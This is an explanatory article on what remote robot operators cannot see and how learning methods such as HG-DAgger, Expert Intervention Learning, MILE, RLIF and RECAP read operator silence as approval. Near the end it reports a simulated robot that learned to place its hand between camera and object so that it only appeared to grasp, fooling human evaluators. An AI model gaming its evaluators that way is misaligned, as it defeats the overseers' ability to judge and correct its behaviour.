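# What remote operators cannot see when they judge a robot's behavior

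## What does a remote operator have to go on?

In remote operation, a person supervises or controls a robot from somewhere else, usually through cameras, a network connection and a screen. This person, called a remote operator or teleoperator, can take control of the robot, stop it or advise it. The established uses are mostly in places where people cannot safely go. *Still Not Solved* (2022), a review of teleoperation interfaces, lists search and rescue, underwater research and work in space. As of 2026, remote operators also look after delivery robots on sidewalks, driverless taxis, factory arms and a few machines in private homes. Many robot-learning methods now use the operator's behavior as training data, including the long stretches when the operator does nothing, so it matters what the operator could see during those stretches.

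Suppose a home robot is clearing a kitchen counter while an operator in another city watches through the camera in its head. The robot pushes a glass aside to make room for a plate. The glass slides toward the edge of the counter, but the camera is pointed at the plate, so the operator can't see the edge and does nothing. This example is imaginary, but Notebookcheck reports that the company 1X says its humanoid NEO can receive scheduled support from a remote expert for household tasks it can't yet do alone.

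A policy is a learned program that turns the robot's sensor readings into actions, here the movements of its arm. An intervention is any act by which the operator stops, corrects or takes over from the policy. Silence is a stretch of operation in which the operator could have intervened but did not. Implicit approval is the reading of silence as a judgment that the robot's behavior was acceptable. On this reading, the operator has just approved of the sliding glass. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) states outright that an expert who does not step in "has implicitly labeled those actions as good enough". *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) likewise trains policies on moments both with and without an intervention.

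### Kinds of remote work

In continuous control, the operator produces every movement. Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes a June 2026 example in which a teleoperator in Mexico cleaned a home in the United States through a humanoid robot for a cleaning service called Gatsby. An operator in this position may well miss the counter's edge too, but has no silence to interpret, because the robot moves only when the operator moves it.

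An operator who watches a policy run and may take over can also stay silent by not intervening. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, call this arrangement human-gated because a person decides when autonomous control stops. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes a system for doing this remotely. Users could control the position and orientation of a robot's hand. They tended to take over when the robot had trouble entering a difficult part of the task, and to hand control back once they were through it. The policy then learned from what they had done. Training a policy on corrections that people give while it is running is called interactive imitation learning.

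Remote assistance is a looser arrangement, in which the robot's software sends a request and a person answers it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the robotaxi company's assistance agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They respond to requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice. If the agents raise no concerns between requests, that is not evidence about the driving, because nobody was judging it. The software also sends no request about a problem it has failed to register. If the kitchen robot's software has no record of an edge near the glass, it does not ask for help, and the operator never looks.

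Some companies use more than one of these arrangements. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven autonomous-vehicle companies, found that remote staff generally give guidance and leave steering, braking and acceleration to the car. But Tesla told the office that its operators can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. At Waymo, only the Event Response Team, a US-based group that handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

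In a fleet, the difference between watching robots and answering their calls is less clear. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, distinguish continuous monitoring from management by exception, where the operator turns to a robot when an alert arrives. Sidewalk delivery tends toward management by exception. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that the Korean company Woowa Brothers' robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance in Seoul without human intervention, and that one operator now supervises more than 20 of them, up from two or three at the start. The percentage doesn't show how much of the distance without intervention a person was watching.

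Remote operators are few compared with the robots in their fleets. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. Serve Robotics also has supervisors who step in, for more than 2,000 sidewalk robots in the United States. In factory work, by contrast, people in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines control Tutor Intelligence's robot arms at a 100-robot facility in Massachusetts to produce training data, the Miami Herald reports. Encord, a San Francisco company that sells recordings of robot movement, was planning in June to open its own teleoperation center, and its co-founder expected robots to keep needing people for "exception handling". How often operators step in on the road is not public, and all seven companies declined to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

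### From the counter to the screen and back

Information about the sliding glass must pass through a sensor, a video encoder, a network and a display before it reaches the operator, who can then send a command that could save it. Information can be lost at each step. The operator's view is everything that reaches the operator about the robot and its surroundings, including images, sound, force signals and status displays.

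Some events happen inside the robot. The policy may have lost track of the glass, or a motor in the wrist may be overheating. These events are part of the robot's internal state, which cameras can't show and which includes its plan, its confidence, its interpretation of the scene, its control mode and the condition of its motors. The operator learns about this state only if a designer has built a display for it, so the information can be missing before the robot sends any picture.

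The viewpoint gap arises at the sensor because a head camera covers a limited field. *Still Not Solved* lists field of view among the technical limits on what operators can do. If the counter's edge is outside the frame, a faster network will not make it visible, but another camera or a turn of the robot's head might.

The loss of touch is less obvious. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands have tactile sensing and force control, so a robot of that kind could register the drag of the glass against its fingers. The operator may still not learn of it. Force feedback, meaning signals that let the operator feel or read the forces at the robot's hand or tool, needs a device or display at the operator's end, and *Still Not Solved* points out that force and touch data are hard to render on a screen or through speakers. The operator can therefore lack touch information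 either because the robot's hand has no sensor or because the operator's equipment has no way to present the reading.

An encoder then shrinks the video to fit through the network by discarding detail. Faint outlines, such as those of a clear glass on a pale counter, are among the details more likely to be lost. Encoding and transmission both add latency, the delay between an event at the robot and its appearance to the operator, or between a command and its effect. Latency can differ a lot between the two directions. Motional, one of the companies that replied to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 80 milliseconds back. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad. The delay gap builds up during encoding and transmission and widens again when the operator's command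 travels back.

The data that reaches the operator still has to fit on a screen. Zhou and colleagues built a display that shows a ceiling view, a head view and a gripper view for each of two robots, six video streams in all. A ceiling camera might show the glass nearing the edge, but the operator would have to be looking at that stream to notice. Four factors help to predict where an operator's attention goes: how conspicuous a region is, how strongly the operator expects something to happen there, how much there is to gain by looking, and how much effort the shift takes. A glass moving slowly in the corner of one of six pictures is hardly conspicuous, and an operator who has watched the robot clear fifty counters without trouble doesn't expect anything to happen there. Adding more cameras can make this worse, since people can attend to only so much at once. One commercial tablet interface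 in *Still Not Solved* spreads its sensor streams over tabs, which gives the operator less to watch at once but may hide the stream that shows the problem.

Judgment depends on situation awareness, a term from aviation that psychologists use for perceiving what matters in a scene, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the glass example, the operator would have to notice the glass and the edge, understand that the arm is pushing the glass toward the edge, and foresee that the arm will not stop by itself. Operators who have been busy with another task must rebuild this awareness when they return to the robot, and a movement the robot starts on its own can disrupt it.

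Then the command travels back to the robot. If the glass slides at 5 centimeters per second, and the gripper camera first shows the edge when the glass is 5 centimeters from it, the glass will reach the edge in one second. With Motional's delays, the connection takes 0.38 seconds of that (0.30 for the picture and 0.08 for the command), which leaves 0.62 seconds for the operator to notice, decide and press a button and for the arm to halt. Motional is a car company, and a home robot's connection could be better or worse. Still, 0.62 seconds is tight even for an operator who is already looking at the right picture, and too short for one who isn't. A hazard is visible in time when its signs reach the operator's view early enough for an intervention to help. By that definition, this hazard was arguably not visible in time, even though it appeared on the screen.

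### Why an operator stays silent

The record of the robot's run contains the operator's silence and no reason for it. There are at least five possibilities:

1. The behavior was acceptable.
2. The operator noticed a flaw and tolerated it.
3. The operator was not attending.
4. The operator could not see the problem.
5. The operator saw the problem too late.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised an exploring robot and afterwards explained why they had intervened. One experienced participant had deliberately tolerated the robot's inefficient route for a while, to give it time to explore, before stepping in. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress. These are participants' own accounts, and the task was navigation, where waiting usually does little harm. The novices' rule would work badly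 in the kitchen, because a robot pushing a glass off a counter appears to be making progress until the glass falls.

*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* classifies hospital incidents using a human-factors taxonomy by Mica Endsley. The taxonomy starts with failures of perception, in which the data was unavailable, hard to detect, unmonitored, misperceived or forgotten. It then covers failures to understand the data and failures to predict what will happen next. The operator who could not see the problem falls under unavailable data, and the one who was not attending falls under unmonitored data. Data that is hard to detect could fit either case. If the glass is twelve pixels wide in the sixth window, an investigator could reasonably blame the operator's attention or the display. "Could not see" also has to cover information that isn't visual, as when an operator watches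 the glass and the edge well but has no way of knowing that the policy has lost track of the glass.

An operator who sees a problem too late may still intervene, a second after it would have helped. The record then shows a correction, but the period without intervention before it is still misleading. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, note that earlier work on imperfect experts assumed that they intervene immediately after an error. In their simulated environments, delayed interventions were less effective than prompt ones at teaching a policy to avoid errors.

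This section is about operators who could not see the problem or saw it too late. They would have acted differently with better information, unlike an operator who saw the flaw and let it pass. Urging them to be more diligent would not help much, though it might help an operator who had looked away. Spencer and colleagues model an expert who leaves the robot alone while its behavior is good enough and takes over as soon as it is not. The expert must therefore know at that moment that the behavior is no longer good enough, and the operator watching the plate had no way to know that.

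## How do learning methods turn silence into approval?

The sliding glass affects the robot's later training only if the training method uses the moments when the operator did nothing. Some methods ignore them. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), for example, trains a policy on what a person does after taking over and discards the rest of the run. Later researchers thought this wasteful, and in trying to use the discarded data, they came to treat the operator's silence as approval.

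### A boundary in the expert's judgment

HG-DAgger modifies an older algorithm, DAgger, in which an expert supplies the correct action for the states a policy visits, often without being in control. Kelly and colleagues argue that people label badly when they are not in control, because they get little feedback from their own choices. In HG-DAgger, the expert watches the policy drive a car, takes over when the car enters an unsafe region, steers it back and returns control. The permitted set, P, consists of the states the expert judges to be safe. A gating function g equals 1 outside P, where the expert drives, and 0 inside P, where the policy drives. P exists only in the expert's judgment, and a researcher can learn about it only from when the expert takes over.

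Each step with g = 1 adds a training example that pairs the policy's observation with the expert's action, and steps with g = 0 add nothing. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the resulting policy never collided or left the road, while a DAgger policy collided once and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little road data for firm conclusions.

HG-DAgger does use the timing of takeovers in one place, to estimate which states are safe. The policy is a group of neural networks, and the spread of their outputs measures its uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues recorded the uncertainty at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to set a threshold. They count states below it as safe. In simulation, policies that started below the threshold had a collision rate about 12 times lower than those that started above it. However, the threshold comes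 entirely from takeovers, so a hazard that the expert never noticed has no influence on it.

Kelly and colleagues model the expert as seeing the full state of the world and the policy as receiving only an observation of it. They reason that people have many sources of information that the policy lacks. That is fair for a driver sitting in the car, but a remote operator may have fewer sources than the robot does. They add in a footnote that their method does not suit settings where the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations", which arguably rules out much remote work.

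### Good, bad and intervention pairs

A policy that copies only recoveries may learn to recover without learning to avoid trouble. Spencer and colleagues show this with a small constructed example in which a robot starts by turning left or right. Turning right leads to no trouble, but turning left leads to a bad place, where the expert always takes over and demonstrates the way out. A policy that always turns left and then copies the way out perfectly has made no copying errors, so HG-DAgger does not change it, and the expert has to keep stepping in.

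Their remedy, Expert Intervention Learning, also uses the steps before the takeover. It works with state-action pairs, each consisting of a situation and what the robot does in it. The pairs that the expert considers good enough form a region G. The method assumes that the expert does not intervene while the robot stays in G, takes over as soon as the robot leaves G, and then steers it back. It also assumes that the expert accepts actions inside G that they would not have chosen.

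Learning methods treat silence as approval by assuming that the expert always takes over as soon as the robot leaves G, the set of good behavior. A robot still running by itself must then be in G. Assuming only that the expert leaves good behavior alone would not be enough, because an expert who is asleep would also meet that condition.

When a run ends in a takeover, the method labels the last fraction αL of the policy's steps "bad" and all earlier steps "good". The expert's steps become intervention pairs for the policy to imitate. The method can also label the first fraction αE of the expert's steps "bad", because the robot may still be in a poor position while the expert is rescuing it.

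Spencer and colleagues then use the labels to learn a cost function, Q(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The policy always picks the action with the lowest cost, and a threshold B separates acceptable costs from unacceptable ones. The number of broken constraints is hard to minimize directly, so they replace each constraint with a hinge loss, a penalty that is zero while the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation.

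| Label | Constraint | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Bad | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Intervention | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

The total loss adds the penalties for good and bad pairs to λ times the penalty for intervention pairs. In the experiments, λ was 1, B was 0 and αE was 0. The researchers chose αL so that the last 15 steps before a takeover counted as bad, which matched how far ahead the car's controller planned. The labels therefore allow for a late takeover only if the delay falls within this fixed window.

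The expert's silence carried information in a test with a one-tenth-scale car learning a right turn. HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of expert control before its policy consistently avoided collisions, compared with 311 for Expert Intervention Learning. But the HG-DAgger policy kept weaving from side to side, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning. HG-DAgger's training data consisted largely of abrupt rescues, while the smooth driving was in the stretches the expert left uncorrected.

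Spencer and colleagues also prove that the method finds a policy whose expected loss is no greater than the best loss achievable in hindsight plus a term that shrinks as training continues. This guarantee does not depend on whether the labels are correct, so if collisions are labeled as good, a policy can satisfy it and still collide every time.

They describe their model of the human as coarse, and leave trust, differences between experts and the expert's state of mind to later work. Their method also needs the expert to be consistent. When an artificial expert in a simulated racing game scored similar-looking states very differently, some bad states got good labels, some good states got bad ones, and the policy's performance stopped improving early. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*,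 decided against interactive imitation learning for a speed controller partly because they did not expect ordinary drivers to intervene consistently. Consistency would not help with a blind spot, though, because an operator whose camera never shows the robot's elbow will consistently miss every elbow collision.

### Silence as a probability

Korkmaz and Bıyık replace the sharp boundary of G with a probability. In MILE, the person compares the action they would take with the action they expect from the robot, and intervenes if the difference is worth the effort. For a human action a_h in state s, the model is

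P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c).

Here a higher Q means a better action, the reverse of its meaning in Expert Intervention Learning. E[Q(s, a_r)] is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot. The model uses an expectation because, in this setup, the person decides before seeing what the robot does next. The effort of intervening is c. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, which makes this a probit model. The full model also averages over the actions the person might take.

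Suppose c is 1 and the human's action is better than the expected robot action by 2. Then P(intervene) is Φ(1), or about 84 percent, and the probability of silence is about 16 percent. If the two actions are equally good, P(intervene) is Φ(−1), or about 16 percent, and silence is likely. The training loss for a silent step is the negative logarithm of the probability of silence, so it is 1.84 with a gap of 2 and 0.17 with no gap. A silent step therefore pushes the learner's estimate of the gap toward a small value.

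MILE trains two neural networks together: a policy, which also models the human's choice of action, and a mental model, which predicts what the human expects the robot to do. The loss gives equal weight to predicting when the human intervenes and to copying what the human does. If the human unexpectedly stays silent, training can therefore change the policy or the mental model. MILE doesn't model the possibility that something was missing from the picture the human saw, because it compares the human's choice with the expected robot action using the same state s for both.

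The effort cost, c, is an improvement because it allows for a person tolerating a small flaw, but the researchers choose its value. In simulation, they tuned it to keep interventions below 30 percent of steps. They then tested the model with ten participants who supervised a robot arm fitting an eight-sided block through a hole. The model predicted interventions better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a rule that always predicted silence. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current state, although people sometimes wait to see whether a robot will fail in a recoverable way. The model also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, so participants watched three runs of the initial policy beforehand.

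### Rewards and weighted copies

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as it can. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so an uncorrected step gets the highest possible reward. But a step's value also depends on later rewards, so an uncorrected step loses value if it leads toward an intervention.

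Luo and colleagues simulated an expert that is very likely to intervene when its own action beats the robot's by more than a set margin. They say this may not fully represent real people, and they found that results worsened as the expert's estimate of the actions' value became less accurate. With a real person supervising, the robot still learned to insert a peg with a 1.5-millimeter tolerance in six rounds. The eight participants in *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to intervene when the robot's progress stalled, but a robot can collide with something without stalling.

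Learning to avoid interventions can go wrong even when the supervisor sees everything. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a supervisor who stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The lander, trained with RLIF, learned to stay away from the ground altogether. They point out that such methods need interventions informative enough to identify the desired behavior, an assumption they call "neither stated nor satisfied in many practical settings". But their own analysis also treats the chance of intervention as a function of the full state and action, and they tested it without human subjects.

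Weighted cloning, a simpler approach, copies both the robot's uncorrected actions and the human's corrections but weights them differently. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* introduces Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which draws equal numbers of corrected and uncorrected steps in each round of training. If a dataset has 900 uncorrected steps and 100 corrected ones, each corrected step counts nine times as much as an uncorrected one. The researchers include the uncorrected steps mainly to limit how far the new policy moves from the old one, and they don't claim that the operator approved of each step. But the policy is still trained to repeat a bad action that went uncorrected, much as if the operator had approved it. On a simulated coffee-machine task with three operators, IWR succeeded in 87.5 percent of attempts and HG-DAgger in 69.6 percent. According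 to Korkmaz and Bıyık, Sirius, a 2023 method, also copies uncorrected robot actions directly but weights them by a different rule.

### Large robot policies

The newest systems start from vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained one to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Their method, RECAP, keeps both the corrected and the uncorrected parts of a run, but does not treat an uncorrected action as good merely because nobody stopped it.

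Each run gets a label for success or failure. A second network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success, and the system uses its predictions to estimate whether each action improved the robot's prospects by more than a set amount. It tags the actions that did "positive" and the rest "negative", and the policy trains on all of them. Human corrections always get the positive tag, which Amin and colleagues call reasonable if experts always correct well. They admit that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that taking over disrupts the run. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts this method to a humanoid for shops, again giving every correction a positive signal and basing the other labels on outcomes.

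This considerably weakens the link between silence and approval, but it relies more on the success label to catch errors. Amin and colleagues did not count an espresso run as successful if the robot spilled the coffee or dropped the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the grounds. Such a label can catch an error that nobody corrected, provided the person who assigns it knows about the error. A knock that neither slows the robot nor changes the visible result would probably go undetected.

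*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) bases approval on what the operator has inspected. Its system, tested on the vision-language-action model X-VLA, shows the operator the motion the policy predicts. When the operator inspects the latest prediction and then hands back control, the system marks that prediction as accepted. But the sequences the system stores as preferred behavior can continue past the handover, and so include policy actions that no one has corrected.

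### An unseen collision at step 4

Suppose a remote operator watches a robot arm reach for a mug in a deep cupboard. At step 4, the arm's elbow hits a jar outside the camera's frame. The motors register the impact, but the operator sees only the gripper moving steadily toward the mug. After step 8, the gripper is about to close at a bad angle, so the operator takes over and completes the grasp in steps 9 and 10.

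The policy controlled eight steps. With αL set to one quarter, Expert Intervention Learning labels steps 1 to 6 good and steps 7 and 8 bad, and treats steps 9 and 10 as intervention pairs. The collision at step 4 is therefore wrongly labeled good. Suppose B is 0, the path through the jar at that step has a cost of −0.2, and a detour around it has a cost of −0.1. The policy took the path through the jar because it had the lower cost. Under the label "good", the hinge loss is max(0, −0.2 − 0) = 0, so this step doesn't change the policy, and it will take the same path next time. Under the label "bad", the loss would be max(0, 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. Training would raise the path's cost toward 0, and once it passed −0.1 the policy would switch to the detour, assuming that the detour's cost stayed the same.

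The other methods treat the same run as follows.

| Method | Step 4, the unseen collision | Step 8, just before the takeover | Steps 9 and 10, operator in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | Discarded | Copied |
| MILE | Evidence that the expected action was good enough | The same | Evidence of a worthwhile correction, and copied |
| RLIF | Reward 0 | Reward −1 | Reward 0 |
| IWR | Copied | Copied | Copied, with four times the weight per step |
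| RECAP | Scored from the run's outcome | Scored from the run's outcome | Tagged positive |

RLIF lowers the value of step 4 somewhat, because an intervention follows at step 8. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, the −1 at step 8 is worth about −0.96 at step 4. But step 4 would have exactly the same value in a run where the elbow missed the jar and the operator made the same takeover, so the penalty contains no information about the collision. HG-DAgger doesn't count the collision as approved, but it doesn't teach the policy to avoid it either.

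### The label and the view

The error arises when the algorithm attaches the operator's judgment to the robot's state and action. Let v(s) be the operator's view when the world is in state s. Let s₁ be the cupboard with the jar behind the frame and s₂ the same cupboard without it, and suppose they look identical on screen, so v(s₁) = v(s₂). The operator sees only the view, so has no basis for intervening in one case but not the other. Yet the same arm movement a is harmful in s₁ and harmless in s₂, so (s₂, a) is in G and (s₁, a) is not. Even the most attentive operator therefore cannot meet the assumption of immediate takeover without also interrupting harmless runs. If the operator stays silent in s₁, the training data records approval of (s₁, a), although the operator accepted only the movement as it appeared in v(s₁).

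A learning system also lacks the full state and has only a record of what the robot's sensors measured. Amin and colleagues note that treating such observations as a complete state is a common simplification that doesn't hold in general. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape while leaving it uncertain what the object's mass or friction is, or whether something is touching it. The robot's record may resolve these uncertainties when the operator's picture doesn't. In the coffee-machine task used to test IWR, remote operators watched a video stream in a web browser, while the policy received the exact positions of the coffee pod and its holder, and signals showing whether the pod, the holder and the gripper's fingers were in contact. The operators' silence therefore became training data for a policy that received contact information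 they could only infer from the video.

The effect of a wrong label depends on what the record contains. If the cupboard robot's policy receives motor readings, it can learn that a blow of that size is acceptable, and may apply this to other cupboards. If it receives only camera images, it can't distinguish s₁ from s₂, and learns that the elbow's path is acceptable whenever a cupboard looks like this one. The motor readings make the first mistake more specific, but someone could also use the logged readings later to discover that the label was wrong.

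## What do the cameras leave out?

In the cupboard example, the operator unknowingly approved a collision because the jar was outside the picture. Researchers call this the keyhole effect, because a person who knows a place only through a robot's camera has to work out what is there as if looking through a keyhole. *Human-Robot Interaction*, a short summary of research for NASA by Sándor, Cross and Chang, lists the likely consequences as more collisions, slower driving and overlooked features of the surroundings. Even a hazard inside the picture can be impossible to recognize, because the robot's arm covers it or a flat image doesn't show how far away it is.

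### What fits in the frame

A camera's coverage follows from its angle of view. If the angle is θ and a flat surface faces the camera at distance d, the picture takes in a strip of width

w = 2d tan(θ/2).

*SPOT* (Fang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture 110 degrees wide and 70 degrees high to represent the ordinary first-person cameras on humanoid robots. At arm's length, taken here as 60 centimeters, the picture covers a strip 1.71 meters wide and 84 centimeters high. With the camera centered on the plate, a counter edge 40 centimeters to the side would be well inside the picture. A camera with a 60-degree-wide view would cover only 69 centimeters, or about 35 on each side, so the operator would not see the edge.

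The strip's width is proportional to its distance from the camera, so the worst gaps are close to the robot. At 20 centimeters, the 110-degree picture is only 57 centimeters wide. An elbow 20 centimeters in front of the camera and 35 centimeters to the side is about 6 centimeters outside the picture. It could be pushing a jar off a shelf while the hand, which is farther away, stays in full view.

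The camera can also miss the floor near the robot. If the camera is level, 1.3 meters above the floor, and can see 35 degrees below horizontal, the nearest floor in the picture is 1.86 meters away. The operator can't see a cup that the robot drops at its feet, and may let the robot step on it. Tilting the camera down by 35 degrees reduces that distance to 47 centimeters, but the picture then shows nothing above the camera's height, such as an open cupboard door that the raised arm could hit. A picture of this size covers only about 16 percent of the directions around the camera, whichever way the camera points.

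### Hazards inside the frame

When a robot reaches for an object such as a cup, its own hand can block the head camera's view. The operator then sees the back of the gripper and infers what the fingers are holding. If a kettle's power cord runs behind the cup, the fingers can close on both, and lifting the cup may pull the kettle off the counter. The operator can't distinguish this grasp from a clean one until the cord goes tight.

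A single camera also loses depth. A cup 6 centimeters wide at a distance of 60 centimeters takes up the same width in the picture as a cup 7 centimeters wide at 70. An operator who misjudges the distance may let the arm knock over a glass that appears to stand behind its path. Two cameras set apart like a pair of eyes restore much of this information, because each records a slightly different image. When Fang and colleagues gave operators one image instead of two, the average time to retrieve two objects on opposite sides of the robot rose from 9.8 to 14.0 seconds. The operators had trouble judging how far the grippers were from the targets and needed several tries.

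Operators also have trouble judging a robot's size and reach from its own cameras. *Tethered Aerial Visual Assistance* (Xiao, Dufek and Murphy, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people had difficulty telling from onboard cameras whether a robot could reach something, and did better with a virtual external camera. The same problem applies to parts of the robot that aren't involved in the task. A humanoid that turns away from the sink holding a pan could swing the handle into someone standing beside it while the forward view shows an empty kitchen.

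Video resolution limits how small a hazard the operator can see. Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence*, captured their robot's video at 2,560 by 720 pixels, then shrank it to 960 by 540 and compressed it for transmission. If a picture 960 pixels wide covered the 1.71-meter strip, each pixel would span 1.8 millimeters, and a charging cable 3 millimeters thick would be less than two pixels wide. The robot's hand could catch the cable before the operator had a fair chance to notice it.

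Poor lighting can hide large objects. When a bright window enters the view, a camera with automatic exposure may darken the whole picture, and the operator may then let the robot walk into a dark stool in shadow. Automatic exposure also hides how bright an object really is. In *ASAP-MO*, Vannini, Dubois and colleagues (2025) used bright lamps to represent radiation in a mock nuclear inspection. The operator watched an automatically exposed image, while the detector used a fixed-exposure copy that the operator could not see.

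Their trial also produced a mismatch between two sensors. The system marked dangerous areas on a map by attaching the camera's light reading to points measured by a lidar, a laser scanner that records distances. When the robot was near a lamp on the ground, the lamp was in the camera's picture but below the lidar's horizontal scan, so the system had no points to attach the reading to and the map showed no danger. An operator who trusted the map could have sent the robot, or later a person, into an area the camera had recorded as hazardous. Attaching the readings to the stored map instead would have solved this, but Vannini and colleagues found it too slow for real-time use.

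### A grasp that only looked like one

Occlusion and missing depth can together make a failed grasp look successful. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a training method, developed with DeepMind, in which a person repeatedly watches two short clips of behavior and picks the better one. A program estimates a reward from these choices, and the policy learns to collect that reward. In one task, a simulated robot was meant to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to estimate.

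The policy needed no concept of a camera or an evaluator for this to happen. Positions that looked right earned more reward, so training moved the hand toward them. A blind spot can therefore create errors as well as hide ones that would have happened anyway, because training can push behavior into it. People who watched each clip solely to judge it, and who had to make an active choice, still rewarded an empty hand, so there is little reason to expect better from an operator who merely let the robot continue.

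The case is weaker evidence about how often present systems fail in this way. It involved one simulated task, judged from one view, and the policy started from random movements. The policy that Amin and colleagues trained to make espresso started as a large pretrained model and learned partly from human corrections, so it was probably much closer to a real grasp. A camera on the gripper, like those in the display that Zhou and colleagues built, would probably have shown that the hand was empty. But any method that trains on judgments made from video has the same weakness in principle, including one in which a person labels whole runs as successes. The white lines fixed the problem for one view of one task, and they would not have helped anyone see a jar outside the frame.

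### Rescue robots and the first camera experiments

Much of the early evidence came from search and rescue. Sándor and colleagues draw partly on a study of the robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center. *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) cites robot competitions and rescue training in which operators became confused because they poorly understood the robot's surroundings. It also quotes an estimate by the roboticist Robin Murphy that better mobility and navigation software would shorten a rescue mission by at most 25 percent unless the operators' situation awareness also improved.

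In *Robotic Camera Control for Remote Exploration* (2004), Hughes and Lewis tested whether a camera that could turn independently of the robot would help operators. Sixty-five people drove a simulated rescue robot for 15 minutes each in a warehouse and a rugged outdoor landscape. Each place contained 12 red cubes, and participants had to find a cube and read the letter on one of its sides. Some had a camera fixed to the front of the robot, some had one that could turn, and others had both, on separate screens. On average, they found 7.2 cubes indoors and 4.0 outdoors.

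People whose camera could turn found more cubes in both settings than people with only a fixed camera. The evidence is somewhat weak, because three of the four comparisons pass the usual threshold for significance only under a one-sided test, which tests for an advantage in one direction. Participants who kept the camera turned away from the robot's heading for longer also found more cubes, but that may be because skilled operators tended to do both.

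An operator with a turning camera also has to remember which way it is pointing. One who forgets that it is pointing left may see an empty picture and assume the way ahead is clear. In a study by Hughes and Lewis, participants with a single turning camera realigned it with the robot 87 times on average, compared with 62 times for those who also had a fixed camera. Some participants had an on-screen compass that showed the directions of both the camera and the robot, but it made no significant difference to the number of cubes they found. Adding a fixed camera to the turning one made no significant difference to that number either.

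Nielsen and colleagues tried to spare operators this work of remembering with a display that placed the video inside a three-dimensional map, at the angle the camera was facing, with a model of the robot in the middle. They compared it with the usual separate windows for video and map. In one experiment, 60 visitors to a science center in St. Louis drove a simulated robot around an unfamiliar room. With separate windows, 17 of 30 people failed to finish, compared with 9 of 30 with the combined display. Many of the failures involved a robot stuck against a wall. Those who finished averaged 14.9 collisions with separate windows and 5.1 with the combined display.

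In another of their experiments, four groups of 44 people looked for flags in a simulated maze. With separate windows, people took about as long on average with a camera that could pan and tilt as with a fixed one (250 seconds compared with 249), but collisions fell from 11.1 to 6.0. With the combined display, the movable camera cut the time from 181 to 157 seconds and collisions from 4.1 to 0.6. A movable camera apparently helps more when the operator doesn't have to keep track of where it points. However, these were flat mazes with accurate maps, and a map of walls would not show a glass on a counter.

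### Dropped objects and head-guided cameras

Humanoid robots add moving arms, swaying cameras and dropped objects to the problem. Fang and colleagues' SPOT system has two fish-eye cameras, whose very wide lenses bend straight lines. It projects their images onto a virtual half-sphere around an operator in a virtual-reality headset. The operator can look around without moving the robot or its cameras. The display also cancels the cameras' rotation as the robot walks and turns.

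Ten operators, seven of them new to teleoperation, performed four tasks 20 times each with SPOT, with the 110-by-70-degree first-person view and with an external view of the robot. In the ordinary first-person condition, they could shift the picture without extra delay by turning their heads. The table gives average completion times, with success rates in parentheses.

| Task | External view | Ordinary first-person view | SPOT |
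|---|---|---|---|
| Recover an object dropped while walking | 25.7 s (79.5%) | 32.1 s (96.5%) | 19.7 s (98%) |
| Retrieve an object off to the side | 9.2 s (99%) | 11.2 s (100%) | 7.4 s (100%) |
| Retrieve two objects on opposite sides | 13.6 s (93.5%) | 15.5 s (99%) | 9.8 s (99.5%) |
| Walk to a light switch and press it | 16.9 s (8%) | 18.2 s (100%) | 11.5 s (100%) |

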